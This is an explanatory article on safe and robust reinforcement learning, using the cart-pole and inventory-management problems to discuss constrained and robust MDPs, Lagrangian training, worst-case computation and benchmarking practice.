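# Cart-pole and inventory management as tests of safe and robust reinforcement learning

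## The two problems and the framework they are used to test

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earn more. Training usually happens mostly in a simulator, where mistakes do no damage. But a simulator only approximates the real machine or market, so a program that does well in it may do badly in practice. A program trained only to maximize reward may also break rules its owners care about, for example by running a motor too fast or overfilling a warehouse. Robust reinforcement learning deals with errors in the simulator, while constrained, or safe, reinforcement learning deals with rules the program must follow regardless of the reward. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to do both at once in a small body of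 work.

Experiments in safe and robust reinforcement learning often use two small problems. In cart-pole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. In inventory management, a seller decides each period how many items to order before knowing how many customers will come.

### Markov decision processes

Researchers describe both problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a transition model $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state.

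Running a policy produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on. The return $G$ is their sum, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinking the later ones, and the value of a policy is its expected return from a starting state:

$$G=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots,\qquad V_{\pi,P}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\bigl[G \mid s_0=s\bigr].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice in the inventory experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The subscript $P$ is needed because the same policy has different values under different transition models.

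### Adding a constraint

A constrained MDP keeps a second running total beside the reward. Each step carries a constraint-cost $c(s,a)$, and the expected discounted total $C_{\pi,P}(s)$, which has the same form as the value with $c$ in place of $r$, must not exceed a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi V_{\pi,P}(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_{\pi,P}(s)\le d.$$

The usual way to solve this is to turn it into a single sum, the Lagrangian:

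$$L(\lambda,\pi)=V_{\pi,P}(s)-\lambda\,\bigl(C_{\pi,P}(s)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of constraint violation. Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and, more slowly, adjusts $\lambda$, raising it while the policy exceeds the constraint limit and lowering it when there is slack. Nobody therefore has to choose the penalty weight in advance. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem that justifies this method for a single known model: if some policy meets the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition), the best value of the Lagrangian problem equals the best value of the constrained one, which means the duality gap is zero.

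### Adding uncertainty about the model

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, a collection of models drawn around a best estimate, the nominal model $\hat P$. The policy has to do well under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} V_{\pi,P}(s).$$

A common set limits how far the next-state probabilities may stray from the nominal ones, adding up the absolute differences:

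$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\bigl\{P:\ \lVert P-\hat P_{s,a}\rVert_1\le\alpha\bigr\}.$$

Suppose the nominal model gives a 10% chance that a certain order leaves the shelf empty. In the worst case allowed by a radius $\alpha$ of 0.2, that chance rises to 20%, with the extra 10 percentage points taken from other outcomes. Some researchers compute the radius from data and others pick it by hand.

Almost all of the theory assumes that the set is rectangular. In the definition that Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use, a set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action, and $s$-rectangular if it is a product of one set per state:

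$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}.$$

The worst case at one state then places no restriction on the worst case at another, and this makes step-by-step calculation possible. In the $(s,a)$-rectangular case the best robust value satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\Bigr],$$

and a computer can solve this by repeated substitution. For sets that are not rectangular, finding even the robust value of a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known.

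This convenience makes the models less realistic. A real pole has the same length at every angle, but a rectangular set allows it to be long when it leans left and short when it leans right. In the inventory problem, an $(s,a)$-rectangular set lets demand depend on the order just placed, so demand can fall exactly when the seller has bought a lot. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) recommends $s$-rectangular models for inventory, in which the worst case cannot depend on the current order, because the order and the day's demand are largely unrelated in reality. These models still allow demand to vary with the stock on the shelf.

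### The robust constrained MDP

Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, joined the two extensions into the robust constrained MDP (RCMDP). Their argument was that a safety budget checked only in the simulator certifies nothing about the real system, so the constraint needs protection against model error at least as much as the reward does. They wrote the problem in terms of costs. In terms of rewards it reads

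$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}V_{\pi,P}(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}C_{\pi,P}(s)\le d.$$

In this formula, the model that is worst for reward is usually not the one that is worst for the constraint. A seller loses the most profit when demand is weak, but may find it hardest to stay within a purchasing limit when demand is strong and stock keeps running out. Because a simulated run can follow only one model at a time, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar let the user choose which of the two worst cases to train on.

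Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, states the problem with a single worst-case model $P^+$, the one that minimises the value, and applies both the reward and the budget to it:

$$\max_\pi V_{\pi,P^+}(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_{\pi,P^+}(s)\le d.$$

A policy that passes this check could still overspend under some other model in the set. Bossens's proposed remedy is to pick the model that is worst for the Lagrangian as a whole,

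$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \bigl[V_{\pi,P}(s)-\lambda\,(C_{\pi,P}(s)-d)\bigr],$$

so that reward and constraint-cost both pull on the choice, in proportions that $\lambda$ sets. Papers that report results "on an RCMDP" may therefore have trained against the worst reward, the worst constraint-cost or the worst mixture of the two. Bossens and Nitanda extend the mixture to several constraints, with one multiplier for each.

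The theory here is also weaker than for an ordinary constrained MDP. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that adding the uncertainty set removes the convexity that the zero-gap theorem relies on. Bossens and Nitanda recover convergence guarantees by assuming that the set is convex and rectangular and that, for every model in it, some policy satisfies all the constraints with some margin.

### Cart-pole

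Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers used pole balancing in the 1960s to test a learning program called BOXES, which divided the possible situations into regions and learned a push for each. Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson used the task in a 1983 paper on neuron-like learning elements, and their version is the one used today. Gymnasium is the most widely used library of test environments, and its reference page, *Cart Pole*, names the 1983 paper as its model. MTEnv, a library for training on many related tasks, credits its code to Sutton's file pole.c. OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, gave the problem a standard programming interface in 2016.

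The state consists of the cart's position $x$, its velocity $\dot x$, the pole's angle from vertical $\theta$, and its angular velocity $\dot\theta$. At each step, the controller must push the cart left or right with a fixed force. The pole pivots on a free joint with no motor, so the controller can influence it only by moving the cart. Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the cart leaves the track or the pole tips too far, or, in the current version, after 500 steps.

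The physical constants hardly vary between implementations. OCaml's *package fehu*, a rewriting of the environment in another programming language, lists them as follows.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | $g$ | 9.8 m/s² |
| Mass of cart | | 1.0 kg |
| Mass of pole | $m$ | 0.1 kg |
| Total mass | $M$ | 1.1 kg |
| Half the pole's length | $\ell$ | 0.5 m |
| Push | $F$ | 10 N, left or right |
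| Time step | $\tau$ | 0.02 s |
| Failure | | cart beyond 2.4 m, or pole beyond 12° |

The variable that the code calls "length" is half the pole's length, a trap that TigerControl, another implementation, flags in a comment. Newton's laws, without friction, give the two accelerations:

$$\ddot\theta=\frac{g\sin\theta-\cos\theta\,\bigl(F+m\ell\dot\theta^2\sin\theta\bigr)/M}{\ell\left(\tfrac43-\tfrac{m\cos^2\theta}{M}\right)},\qquad
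\ddot x=\frac{F+m\ell\bigl(\dot\theta^2\sin\theta-\ddot\theta\cos\theta\bigr)}{M}.$$

At each step the simulator computes the accelerations, adds $\tau$ times the velocities to the position and angle, and adds $\tau$ times the accelerations to the velocities.

If the cart is at rest with the pole exactly upright and is pushed right, the formulas give $\ddot\theta\approx-14.6$ radians/s² and $\ddot x\approx9.8$ m/s². After one step, the cart is moving right at 0.195 m/s and the pole is tipping left at 0.29 radians per second. Without pushes, gravity would tip a pole from rest at 1 degree to the failure limit of 12 degrees in about 0.8 seconds, or 40 steps. A pole twice as long would take about 1.1 seconds, but each push would turn it only half as fast. This is why robustness tests often change the pole length. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025),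 for example, multiplies it by a scale factor.

Standard cart-pole is deterministic once the episode has begun, and *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) uses it for that reason. The only uncertainty is about the constants, whereas the inventory problem combines uncertainty about the model with demand that stays random even when the model is perfect. Later authors have altered cart-pole to suit their methods. Bossens and Nitanda add Gaussian noise to each next state, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the two pushes with any force between −10 and 10 newtons.

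### Inventory management

The inventory problem comes from operations research and is older than reinforcement learning. *gym-invmgmt* (2026), a benchmarking framework for ordering methods, traces the sequential version to Richard Bellman's 1957 work on dynamic programming and Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on MDPs. It also lists Herbert Scarf's 1958 treatment of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose a single order before seeing demand. Scarf looked for the order with the best worst-case profit, so inventory research considered planning against the least favourable demand before the robust MDP was developed. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) still uses a version of the inventory problem adapted from Puterman as one of its five benchmarks, with up to 256 stock levels and three possible order sizes.

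In the single-product version the state $s$ is the number of items in stock and the action $a$ is the number ordered. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) describes the usual sequence of a day. The order arrives at once, stock rises to $s+a$ or to the capacity of the store if that is lower, random demand $D$ takes items away, and the rest stays on the shelf. If customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere, and the store has room for the order, the next stock level and the reward are

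$$s'=\max(0,\ s+a-D),\qquad r=3.99\,\min(D,\ s+a)-2.49\,a-0.03\,s'.$$

Russel, Behzadian and Petrik set a sale price of 3.99, a purchase cost of 2.49 and a holding cost of 0.03 for each unsold item. Their demand follows a normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 3. Bossens keeps the same prices but scales demand with the size of the store, setting the mean to a quarter of the number of stock levels and the standard deviation to a sixth of that number. Profits from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

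The prices make it much worse to run out than to overstock. A missed sale loses a margin of 1.50, while a leftover item costs 0.03 plus a little interest on money spent early. Without constraints the best rule is a base-stock policy, which brings stock up to a fixed level $y$ each period. Over a long horizon, the level satisfies

$$\Pr(D\le y)=\frac{3.99-2.49}{3.99+0.03-0.99\times2.49}\approx0.965,$$

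which for a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3 comes to about 13 items.

Bossens's constraint is a purchasing limit, $L(s)$, equal to mean demand plus one standard deviation when the stock is 2 or less, and mean demand otherwise. The constraint-cost is the amount by which the order $a$ exceeds this limit, $c=\max(0,\ a-L(s))$. With a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, the seller may order up to 11 items when the stock is 2 or less, and up to 8 otherwise.

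Suppose the seller has 4 items and orders 10, so 14 are available, and nine customers come. Sales bring in $9\times3.99=35.91$, the order costs $10\times2.49=24.90$, and the 5 leftover items cost $5\times0.03=0.15$ to hold. The reward is $35.91-24.90-0.15=10.86$. Because the seller's stock was above 2, the order limit was 8, so the constraint-cost is 2. At a multiplier of 50, where Bossens starts training on this problem, the period contributes $10.86-50\times2=-89.14$ to the Lagrangian.

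If the seller had kept to the limit and ordered 8, the reward would have been 15.90 with no constraint-cost. The larger order earned less because of that day's demand. If 14 customers had come, ordering 10 would have earned 30.96, compared with 27.96 for ordering 8. Bossens avoids this noise by using the expected reward over the demand distribution instead of the reward for a single draw.

The best unconstrained rule is a base-stock policy with a level of 13, which mostly reorders whatever it has just sold. By a rough calculation from the numbers above, its average excess is about 0.7 items per period, well above the roughly 0.1 that Bossens's budget allows.

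### From one product to several

With $n$ products the state becomes a vector of stock levels and the action a vector of orders. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* writes the transition as

$$X_{t+1}=\bigl(\min\{X_t+A_t,\ b\}-D_{t+1}\bigr)_+,$$

where $b$ lists a separate capacity for each product, the minimum applies product by product, and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. Because every capacity is separate, the products interact only if their demands do.

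A shared limit changes this, because ordering more of one product leaves less room for the others. If all products occupy one warehouse, the natural rule is $\sum_i w_i x_i\le H$, where $w_i is the space that one unit of product $i$ takes up. *Constrained Deep Inventory Management Using Forward-Backward SDEs* (2026) combines both kinds of rule, with two limits for each product and four budgets that all the products share. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of products. One product with 30 stock levels has 30 states and three such products have 27,000, so a table of values soon becomes impractical.

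Bossens and Nitanda also report results on "inventory management", with one product and with three, but their task differs from the one above with prices of 2.49 and 3.99. Their model comes from a different line of work. Stock is a real number and may go negative, the next stock level follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on fixed features of the state and action, and none of the prices above appear.

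### What the constraints look like

For cart-pole, researchers have limited the cart's speed, its position, and the angle of the pole. Bossens and Nitanda limited speed, with a constraint-cost of $|\dot x|-0.15$ at each step and the requirement that the expected discounted total stay at or below zero. Under the standard constants, a single push from rest takes the cart to 0.195 m/s, which is above the 0.15 m/s threshold. The constraint can still be satisfied because it applies to the total, so the negative constraint-cost of slow steps can offset the positive constraint-cost of fast ones.

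Mukhopadhyay and colleagues treat cart positions more than 1 metre from the centre as unsafe, and in a second version they also penalise pole angles above 8 degrees. Both limits are tighter than the thresholds that end an episode, so a policy can violate them and keep collecting reward. Setting a limit at the failure point would add little, because a policy already stops earning reward when it fails.

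The purchasing limit is one of several ways to constrain the inventory problem. Capacity can be built into the transition model, as in the vector equation above, where excess stock never enters the store, or it can be a constraint that the policy has to learn to respect. In their three-product problem, Bossens and Nitanda give each product its own constraint-cost, $a_j-0.5\,s_j$, which discourages selling more than half of the stock at once. Their one-product constraint is harder to interpret because the text describes a rule against selling faster than buying, while the formula, $0.01\,(a^2-s)$, penalises large transactions in either direction and rewards a high stock.

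A shopkeeper would probably think first of a service-level constraint, which would fit the framework easily with unmet demand as the constraint-cost. *Constrained Deep Inventory Management Using Forward-Backward SDEs* reports the fill rate, the share of demand met from stock, as an outcome rather than constraining it. In one experiment the fill rate averaged 0.562, so a policy trained to respect storage and purchasing limits left about 44% of demand unmet.

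### What a budget on an expected sum permits

Every budget in the standard framework limits an expected discounted sum, which can stay small even when a policy badly violates the constraint at individual moments. Bossens's inventory budget is 6.0 over an episode of 100 periods, which allows about one excess item every ten periods. A policy whose only violation is ordering 6 items too many in the first period also meets it. So does one whose only violation is ordering 16 too many in the last period, when the discount reduces each item's weight to 0.37. Because the sum is averaged over episodes, a policy can also order 12 too many at the start of every second episode and nothing in excess otherwise. For testing, Bossens removes the discount and raises the budget to match, to about 9.5 items per episode. Late violations then count as much as early ones, but a policy can still concentrate its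 violations in a single period or in some of the episodes.

Whether occasional violations matter depends on what the constraint represents. An occasional oversized order is a nuisance to a supplier, and the contract may specify only a yearly average. In cart-pole, however, running off the track even once is a failure.

Control engineers often impose limits at every instant instead. *Safe Optimal Control using Log Barrier Constrained iLQR* (2026) does so on the harder swing-up version of cart-pole, where the pole starts hanging down. Its method uses known equations of motion to plan a trajectory that keeps the cart within 0.2 metres of the centre and the force within 2 newtons. When only the force limit was imposed, the cart went past the position limit.

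Mukhopadhyay and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning by limiting the peak, the largest constraint-cost anywhere along the trajectory. For cart-pole, the permitted peak is 2. The constraint-cost is $|x|$ once the cart is more than 1 metre from the centre, and 10 if the episode ends before step 450. The limit therefore forbids an early fall but allows the cart to be 1.9 metres from the centre, well outside the region they describe as safe.

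Changing from a sum to a peak also undermines the Lagrangian method, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove with a small example. In its one active state, "stop" gives a reward of 4, ends the episode and has no constraint-cost. "Continue" gives a reward of 8, has a constraint-cost of 0.5 and leads back to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak may not exceed 0.4. Among policies that use the same probabilities at every step, the best one stops with probability 0.2 and has an expected return of about 25.7, whereas the Lagrangian gives 64.8.

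The discrepancy arises because a policy that draws afresh at every step cannot reproduce the result of a single weighted coin toss at the outset. If that toss decided between continuing for ever (probability 0.8, return 80) and stopping at once (probability 0.2, return 4), it would earn exactly 64.8 with an expected peak of 0.4. Changing the penalty weight $\lambda$ on violations does not lead to the right answer either. At any $\lambda$, either always continuing or always stopping does at least as well as every mixture, so nothing makes training that adjusts $\lambda$ settle on 0.2. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore drop the multiplier and use a rule that works on the constraint while the estimated peak is too high and on the reward otherwise.

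## The case for small problems whose answers can be computed

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues could show the Lagrangian method failing under a peak constraint because their example was small enough to solve exactly. Researchers who test theory on small problems want to check whole algorithms the same way, by calculating the correct answer separately and measuring the algorithm's error against it. On a large task, nobody knows the best possible score, so researchers can only rank methods against one another and may mistake the best of several poor policies for a good one.

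### Calculating the worst case

The robust Bellman update solves the equation for the best robust value by repeated substitution. Given a guess $V_k$, it computes the worst-case value of each action in each state, then uses the highest value in each state as the next guess, $V_{k+1}$. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial size takes at most about 460 sweeps.

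The outer maximum only compares a few actions. Most of the computation is in the inner minimum, which the literature describes as the move of an imagined adversary who sees the action and then picks the worst next-state probabilities in the set. For the set that limits the sum of absolute differences (the $L_1$ set), the adversary only needs to sort the next states by value. Shifting one unit of probability uses two units of the radius, one where it leaves and one where it arrives, so a radius $\alpha$ allows a shift of $\alpha/2$. The adversary adds $\alpha/2$ to the worst state and takes the same amount from the best state, then from the second best if the first runs out.

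Suppose three next states have values 0, 5 and 10 and nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The nominal expected value is 5.5. With a radius of 0.4, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability from the best state to the worst, and the expected value falls to 3.5. Larger radii lower it further.

| Radius | Probabilities of the states worth 0, 5 and 10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 5.5 |
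| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.6 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

Each 0.1 increase in the radius adds half a point to the loss until the radius reaches 0.6. Beyond that, the best state's probability is zero, so the adversary has to take probability from the middle state, and each further 0.1 adds a quarter of a point.

A lower bound provides a quick check on such calculations. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019) prove in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* that the worst case is never lower than the nominal expectation minus half the radius times the gap between the highest and lowest values. Here the bound is $5.5-0.2\times10=3.5$, which equals the true worst case. At a radius of 1.0, the bound is 0.5 but the true worst case is 1.5, because the formula does not include the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative.

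Some sets weight the next states, so that errors about certain states use up more of the radius. Sorting the states by value alone then gives the wrong answer. In a four-state example from *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020), the worst state carries twice the weight of the second worst. The adversary first moves probability from the best state to the second worst, because this does slightly more damage per unit of radius, and only later moves it on to the worst. The algorithm in the paper accounts for the weights by tracing the worst distribution as the radius grows from zero, changing two probabilities at a time.

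The robust update can also reverse a decision. Suppose the action in the table is a risky order, and a cautious order earns the same immediate reward but always leads to the middle state. Under the nominal model, the risky order has the higher value, 5.5 against 5. With a radius of 0.4 for each action, the adversary lowers the risky order's value to 3.5 and the cautious order's to 4, so the robust choice is the cautious order.

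In an $s$-rectangular set, the adversary has one radius for all the actions in a state and must divide it before seeing which action the policy draws. Let the total be 0.4 again. A policy that always orders cautiously still guarantees only 4, because the adversary uses the whole radius on that order. A policy that takes the risky order a third of the time and the cautious one otherwise guarantees 4.5, because its nominal expectation is about 5.17 and the adversary can remove only 0.67 however it divides the radius. The best policy for such a set may therefore have to be random. Ho and colleagues find the guaranteed value by calculating the radius needed to push every action down to some level $u$, then searching for the $u$ that uses exactly the available radius. In this example $u$ is 4.5, and each order takes 0.2 of the radius.

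These methods have made it practical to compute answers for larger problems. Ho and colleagues report that the worst-case running time of a general linear-programming solver on the inner problem grows as the number of states to the power 4.5, while that of their unweighted method grows only slightly faster than the number of states. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a further speed-up of up to 30 times over an earlier version of that method on the largest $L_1$ problems. These methods all require an explicit model, which most reinforcement learning does without, but *Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* (2022) argues that fast exact updates are also a building block for methods that learn without a model.

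### Turning an exact answer into a measured error

The update provides its own error estimate. Ho and colleagues prove that if $\pi$ is the policy that the update selects from $V_k$, its robust value $V_\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_s\bigl|V^*(s)-V_\pi(s)\bigr|\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\bigl|V_{k+1}(s)-V_k(s)\bigr|,$$

where $V^*$ is the best robust value. With $\gamma=0.99$ the multiplier is 200, so when a sweep changes no state by more than 0.01, the policy is within 2 of the optimum. In the single-product inventory problem the best nominal policy earns a discounted total somewhat under 1,200, so an error of 2 is about 0.2% of that. An experimenter can compute such a reference policy first and then see how far a learning algorithm falls short of it.

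A budget on the total constraint-cost makes the decisions in different states depend on each other, and the robust Bellman update does not solve the robust constrained problem. Two exact calculations are still possible for a finite problem with a rectangular uncertainty set.

One use of a small problem is to audit a finished policy. Ho and colleagues show that once the policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP whose actions are choices of transition probabilities. An experimenter can solve this MDP once for the policy's lowest return and once for its highest constraint-cost. The highest constraint-cost shows whether the policy stays within its budget under every model in the set.

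The other is a ceiling on the return. For any fixed multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, replacing the reward by $r-\lambda c$ gives a robust MDP without constraints, which the update does solve. Its optimal value plus $\lambda d$ is at least as high as the robust return of any policy that meets the budget under every model, because $C-d$ is never positive for such a policy and subtracting $\lambda(C-d)$ therefore cannot lower its return. The experimenter can try many values of $\lambda$ and keep the lowest ceiling. If that ceiling is 100 and an audited policy guarantees 95, no policy that meets the budget can guarantee more than 5 above it. The ceiling is valid but may be loose, because the zero-gap theorem for ordinary constrained MDPs does not carry over to robust ones.

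Testing by simulation can't guarantee that the worst case has been found. Bossens and Nitanda measure worst-case performance by the lowest score over many altered environments, and caution that the true worst case may not be among them.

*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* could plot each method's value estimates against the true returns of its policies because the model of its inventory problem was known. The problem has 50 stock levels, 50 possible orders and demand spread evenly from 0 to 49. The methods had to represent the values of all 2,500 state-action pairs with 75 randomly generated features. The paper is about learning with approximate value functions, and its methods are neither robust nor constrained.

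Two of the older methods estimated their own returns very accurately but still produced worse policies than the paper's main method, which is designed to underestimate them. A third older method tended to overestimate, sometimes predicting more than the best achievable value. A plot of returns alone would have shown which policy performed best, but it would not have ruled out accurate estimates as the reason or revealed that some predictions were impossibly high.

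### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

A policy's return can vary because the world is random or because nobody knows which model is right. The literature calls the first aleatoric and the second epistemic uncertainty. If $M$ stands for the unknown model, the variance of the return $G$ splits into the two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid M)\bigr]}_{\text{random events}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_M\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]\bigr)}_{\text{unknown model}}.$$

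Both terms matter in the inventory problem. By a rough calculation with the prices given earlier, random demand gives the profit over 100 periods a standard deviation of about 45, while an error of one item in the assumed mean demand shifts that profit by about 140. In standard cart-pole, which is deterministic, the first term is close to zero.

Russel and colleagues, in their 2020 work on entropic risk, used this difference to tell apart two methods that are easy to confuse. Both are cautious about uncertain outcomes, and both measure caution with the entropic risk

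$$\rho_\alpha(X)=-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\alpha X}\bigr].$$

This measure weights bad outcomes heavily. For an even chance of 0 or 10 and $\alpha=0.9$, the value used in the experiments, it gives 0.77 instead of the mean of 5. If $X$ is certain, it returns $X$. A risk-averse method applies the measure to random events under a single model, while a soft-robust method applies it to the expected return across many plausible models and requires the result to stay above a threshold.

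The risk-averse and soft-robust methods did about equally well on the inventory problem, with the soft-robust one slightly ahead on both mean and variance. The difference between them showed clearly only on cart-pole. There, the risk-averse method's returns varied as much as those of a method with no caution at all, because there were no random transitions for it to guard against. The soft-robust method cut the variance by more than half and lowered the average return only slightly.

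The separation was less clean than this description suggests, because Russel and colleagues fitted a linear model to cart-pole data and grouped nearby states together, which adds its own errors. The result is still in the direction the theory predicts. Noise in the cart-pole also doesn't necessarily spoil the test. Bossens and Nitanda add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0003 in each variable, whereas one push changes the cart's speed by 0.195 m/s.

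### Cost and repeatability

Small problems also allow a great deal of testing. Bossens and Nitanda test each cart-pole algorithm at 11 levels of distortion. At each level they try 16 perturbations, which are all the combinations of raising or lowering four parameters. They repeat this for 10 training runs with different random seeds and simulate 100 episodes each time:

$$11\times16\times10\times100=176{,}000\ \text{episodes}.$$

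They do so for 14 algorithms and two lengths of training, which makes about 4.9 million test episodes on cart-pole alone. Their longest experiments typically take no more than two hours on four CPUs. A physical cart would need two seconds for each full episode of 100 steps, so one algorithm's tests would keep it running for about four days, not counting the time to alter the machine between perturbations.

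The main benefit of runs that need little compute is that researchers can use more seeds, which matters because two training runs of the same algorithm can end in very different policies. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* averages over 100 seeds on the inventory problem but only five on its simulated walking and swimming robots. If runs varied equally on both, the average over 100 would be about 4.5 times as precise. Bossens and Nitanda plot the standard error across their ten seeds during training, but the standard errors in their test results measure variation across test environments. The test results therefore do not show how much the ten trained policies differed on the tests.

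These problems also persist in theoretical work partly because they need little computation. Among the papers already introduced, the 2026 study of the complexity of robust MDPs uses an inventory problem and the 2025 study of online robust learning uses cart-pole. Another reason is that researchers reuse tasks from earlier papers. Bossens and Nitanda took their cart-pole and one-product inventory tasks from earlier work on robust MDPs by Qiuhao Wang and Marek Petrik, reused some of its code and added constraints. A shared task makes it easier to see what a new method contributes, as long as the task stays the same. But Bossens and Nitanda also made the cart-pole uncertainty set five times as wide and shortened the episodes, so the scores in the two papers are not directly comparable.

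Ian Osband and colleagues at DeepMind made the general case for small tests in 2019 with the Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning. They designed each experiment in the suite to be simple and fast, to test one ability such as exploration or memory, and to come in versions of increasing difficulty so that researchers could see where an algorithm starts to fail. The suite includes cart-pole, with some versions that have noisy or rescaled rewards. None of the cart-pole versions imposes a separate safety budget or changes the physical constants after training, so a good score on the suite is not evidence of robustness to model error.

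### The trouble with cart-pole

The argument for using problems with exact answers applies to a small inventory with whole numbers of items. It applies much less well to cart-pole, because position, speed and angle are continuous and no finite table can list every state. The inventory tasks of Bossens and Nitanda have the same difficulty, since their stock levels are real numbers.

Dividing cart-pole's state space into 50 intervals for each of its four variables gives 6.25 million cells, which a computer can handle, but the cells are still too coarse for the physics. Each position interval is 9.6 cm wide, and after one push from rest the cart moves about 4 mm per time step. At that speed it would need about 25 steps to cross a cell. A table that records only the cell must either leave the cart where it is or give it a small probability of moving to the next cell. The second option makes a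 deterministic problem random, which removes the property that made cart-pole useful for isolating model error.

The $L_1$ set is also a poor fit for cart-pole. Unless the experimenter restricts which next states are possible, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 5% of the probability at every step from the predicted state to a fallen pole. Even a perfect controller would then keep the pole up for 100 steps only 0.6% of the time, so the exact answer to this problem would not help anyone build a controller.

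Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in 2018 for another kind of solvable problem, with continuous states. If the next state is a linear function of the present state and the control, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic, a standard matrix equation from control theory gives the best controller. An experimenter can then measure how much a learning algorithm loses by not knowing the model. Recht held that a method that behaves badly on linear problems shouldn't be trusted on harder ones. Good results on linear problems don't show that a method will work on harder ones, only that it is worth testing there.

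Cart-pole is almost linear near the upright position. Replacing $\sin\theta$ by $\theta$ causes an error of only 0.7% at the failure angle of 12 degrees. The linear solution is therefore a sensible reference when the controller can apply any force, as in the version used by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. It is not optimal for the standard task, which allows only two forces and gives a reward of 1 for every step regardless of how far the pole leans.

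For reward alone, the maximum possible return on the standard task is a simpler reference. A policy can earn at most 1 per step, so over 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.99 the maximum is 63.4, and several of the unconstrained methods that Bossens and Nitanda trained come very close to it. Once the speed limit applies, that maximum may be out of reach, and the best constrained return can't be found just by inspecting the task's rules.

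The cart-pole tests follow 16 straight lines from the nominal model to the corners of the uncertainty set, and the worst model could lie between those lines. A more thorough search could use a full grid of 11 values for each of the four parameters, which gives 14,641 environments. Testing ten trained policies from ten starting positions in each environment would take about 1.5 million episodes, roughly eight times the present number. The grid would still leave gaps between its points, so, unlike the inventory calculation, it would not prove a worst case.

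## The case for simple tasks with realistic faults added

Even when researchers test a full grid of the cart-pole's physical parameters, they simulate a machine that otherwise works perfectly. The controller reads the exact state, and each push takes effect at once. On a real cart, motors respond late, sensors stick or drop out, and bearings wear. Some researchers keep the simple task and add these faults to the simulator. They can increase each fault from having no effect to making the task impossible, see where a method fails, and compare the result with a well-known fault-free score.

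### The Real-World RL suite

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning in practice, including delays, safety limits, conditions that change or that no sensor measures, and the need to learn from little data. These problems rarely arise in research simulators, where data is almost unlimited and a bad action does no real harm. *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) points out that well-known successes, such as those in Go and StarCraft, came where a simulator existed or the real environment was quick and cheap to use.

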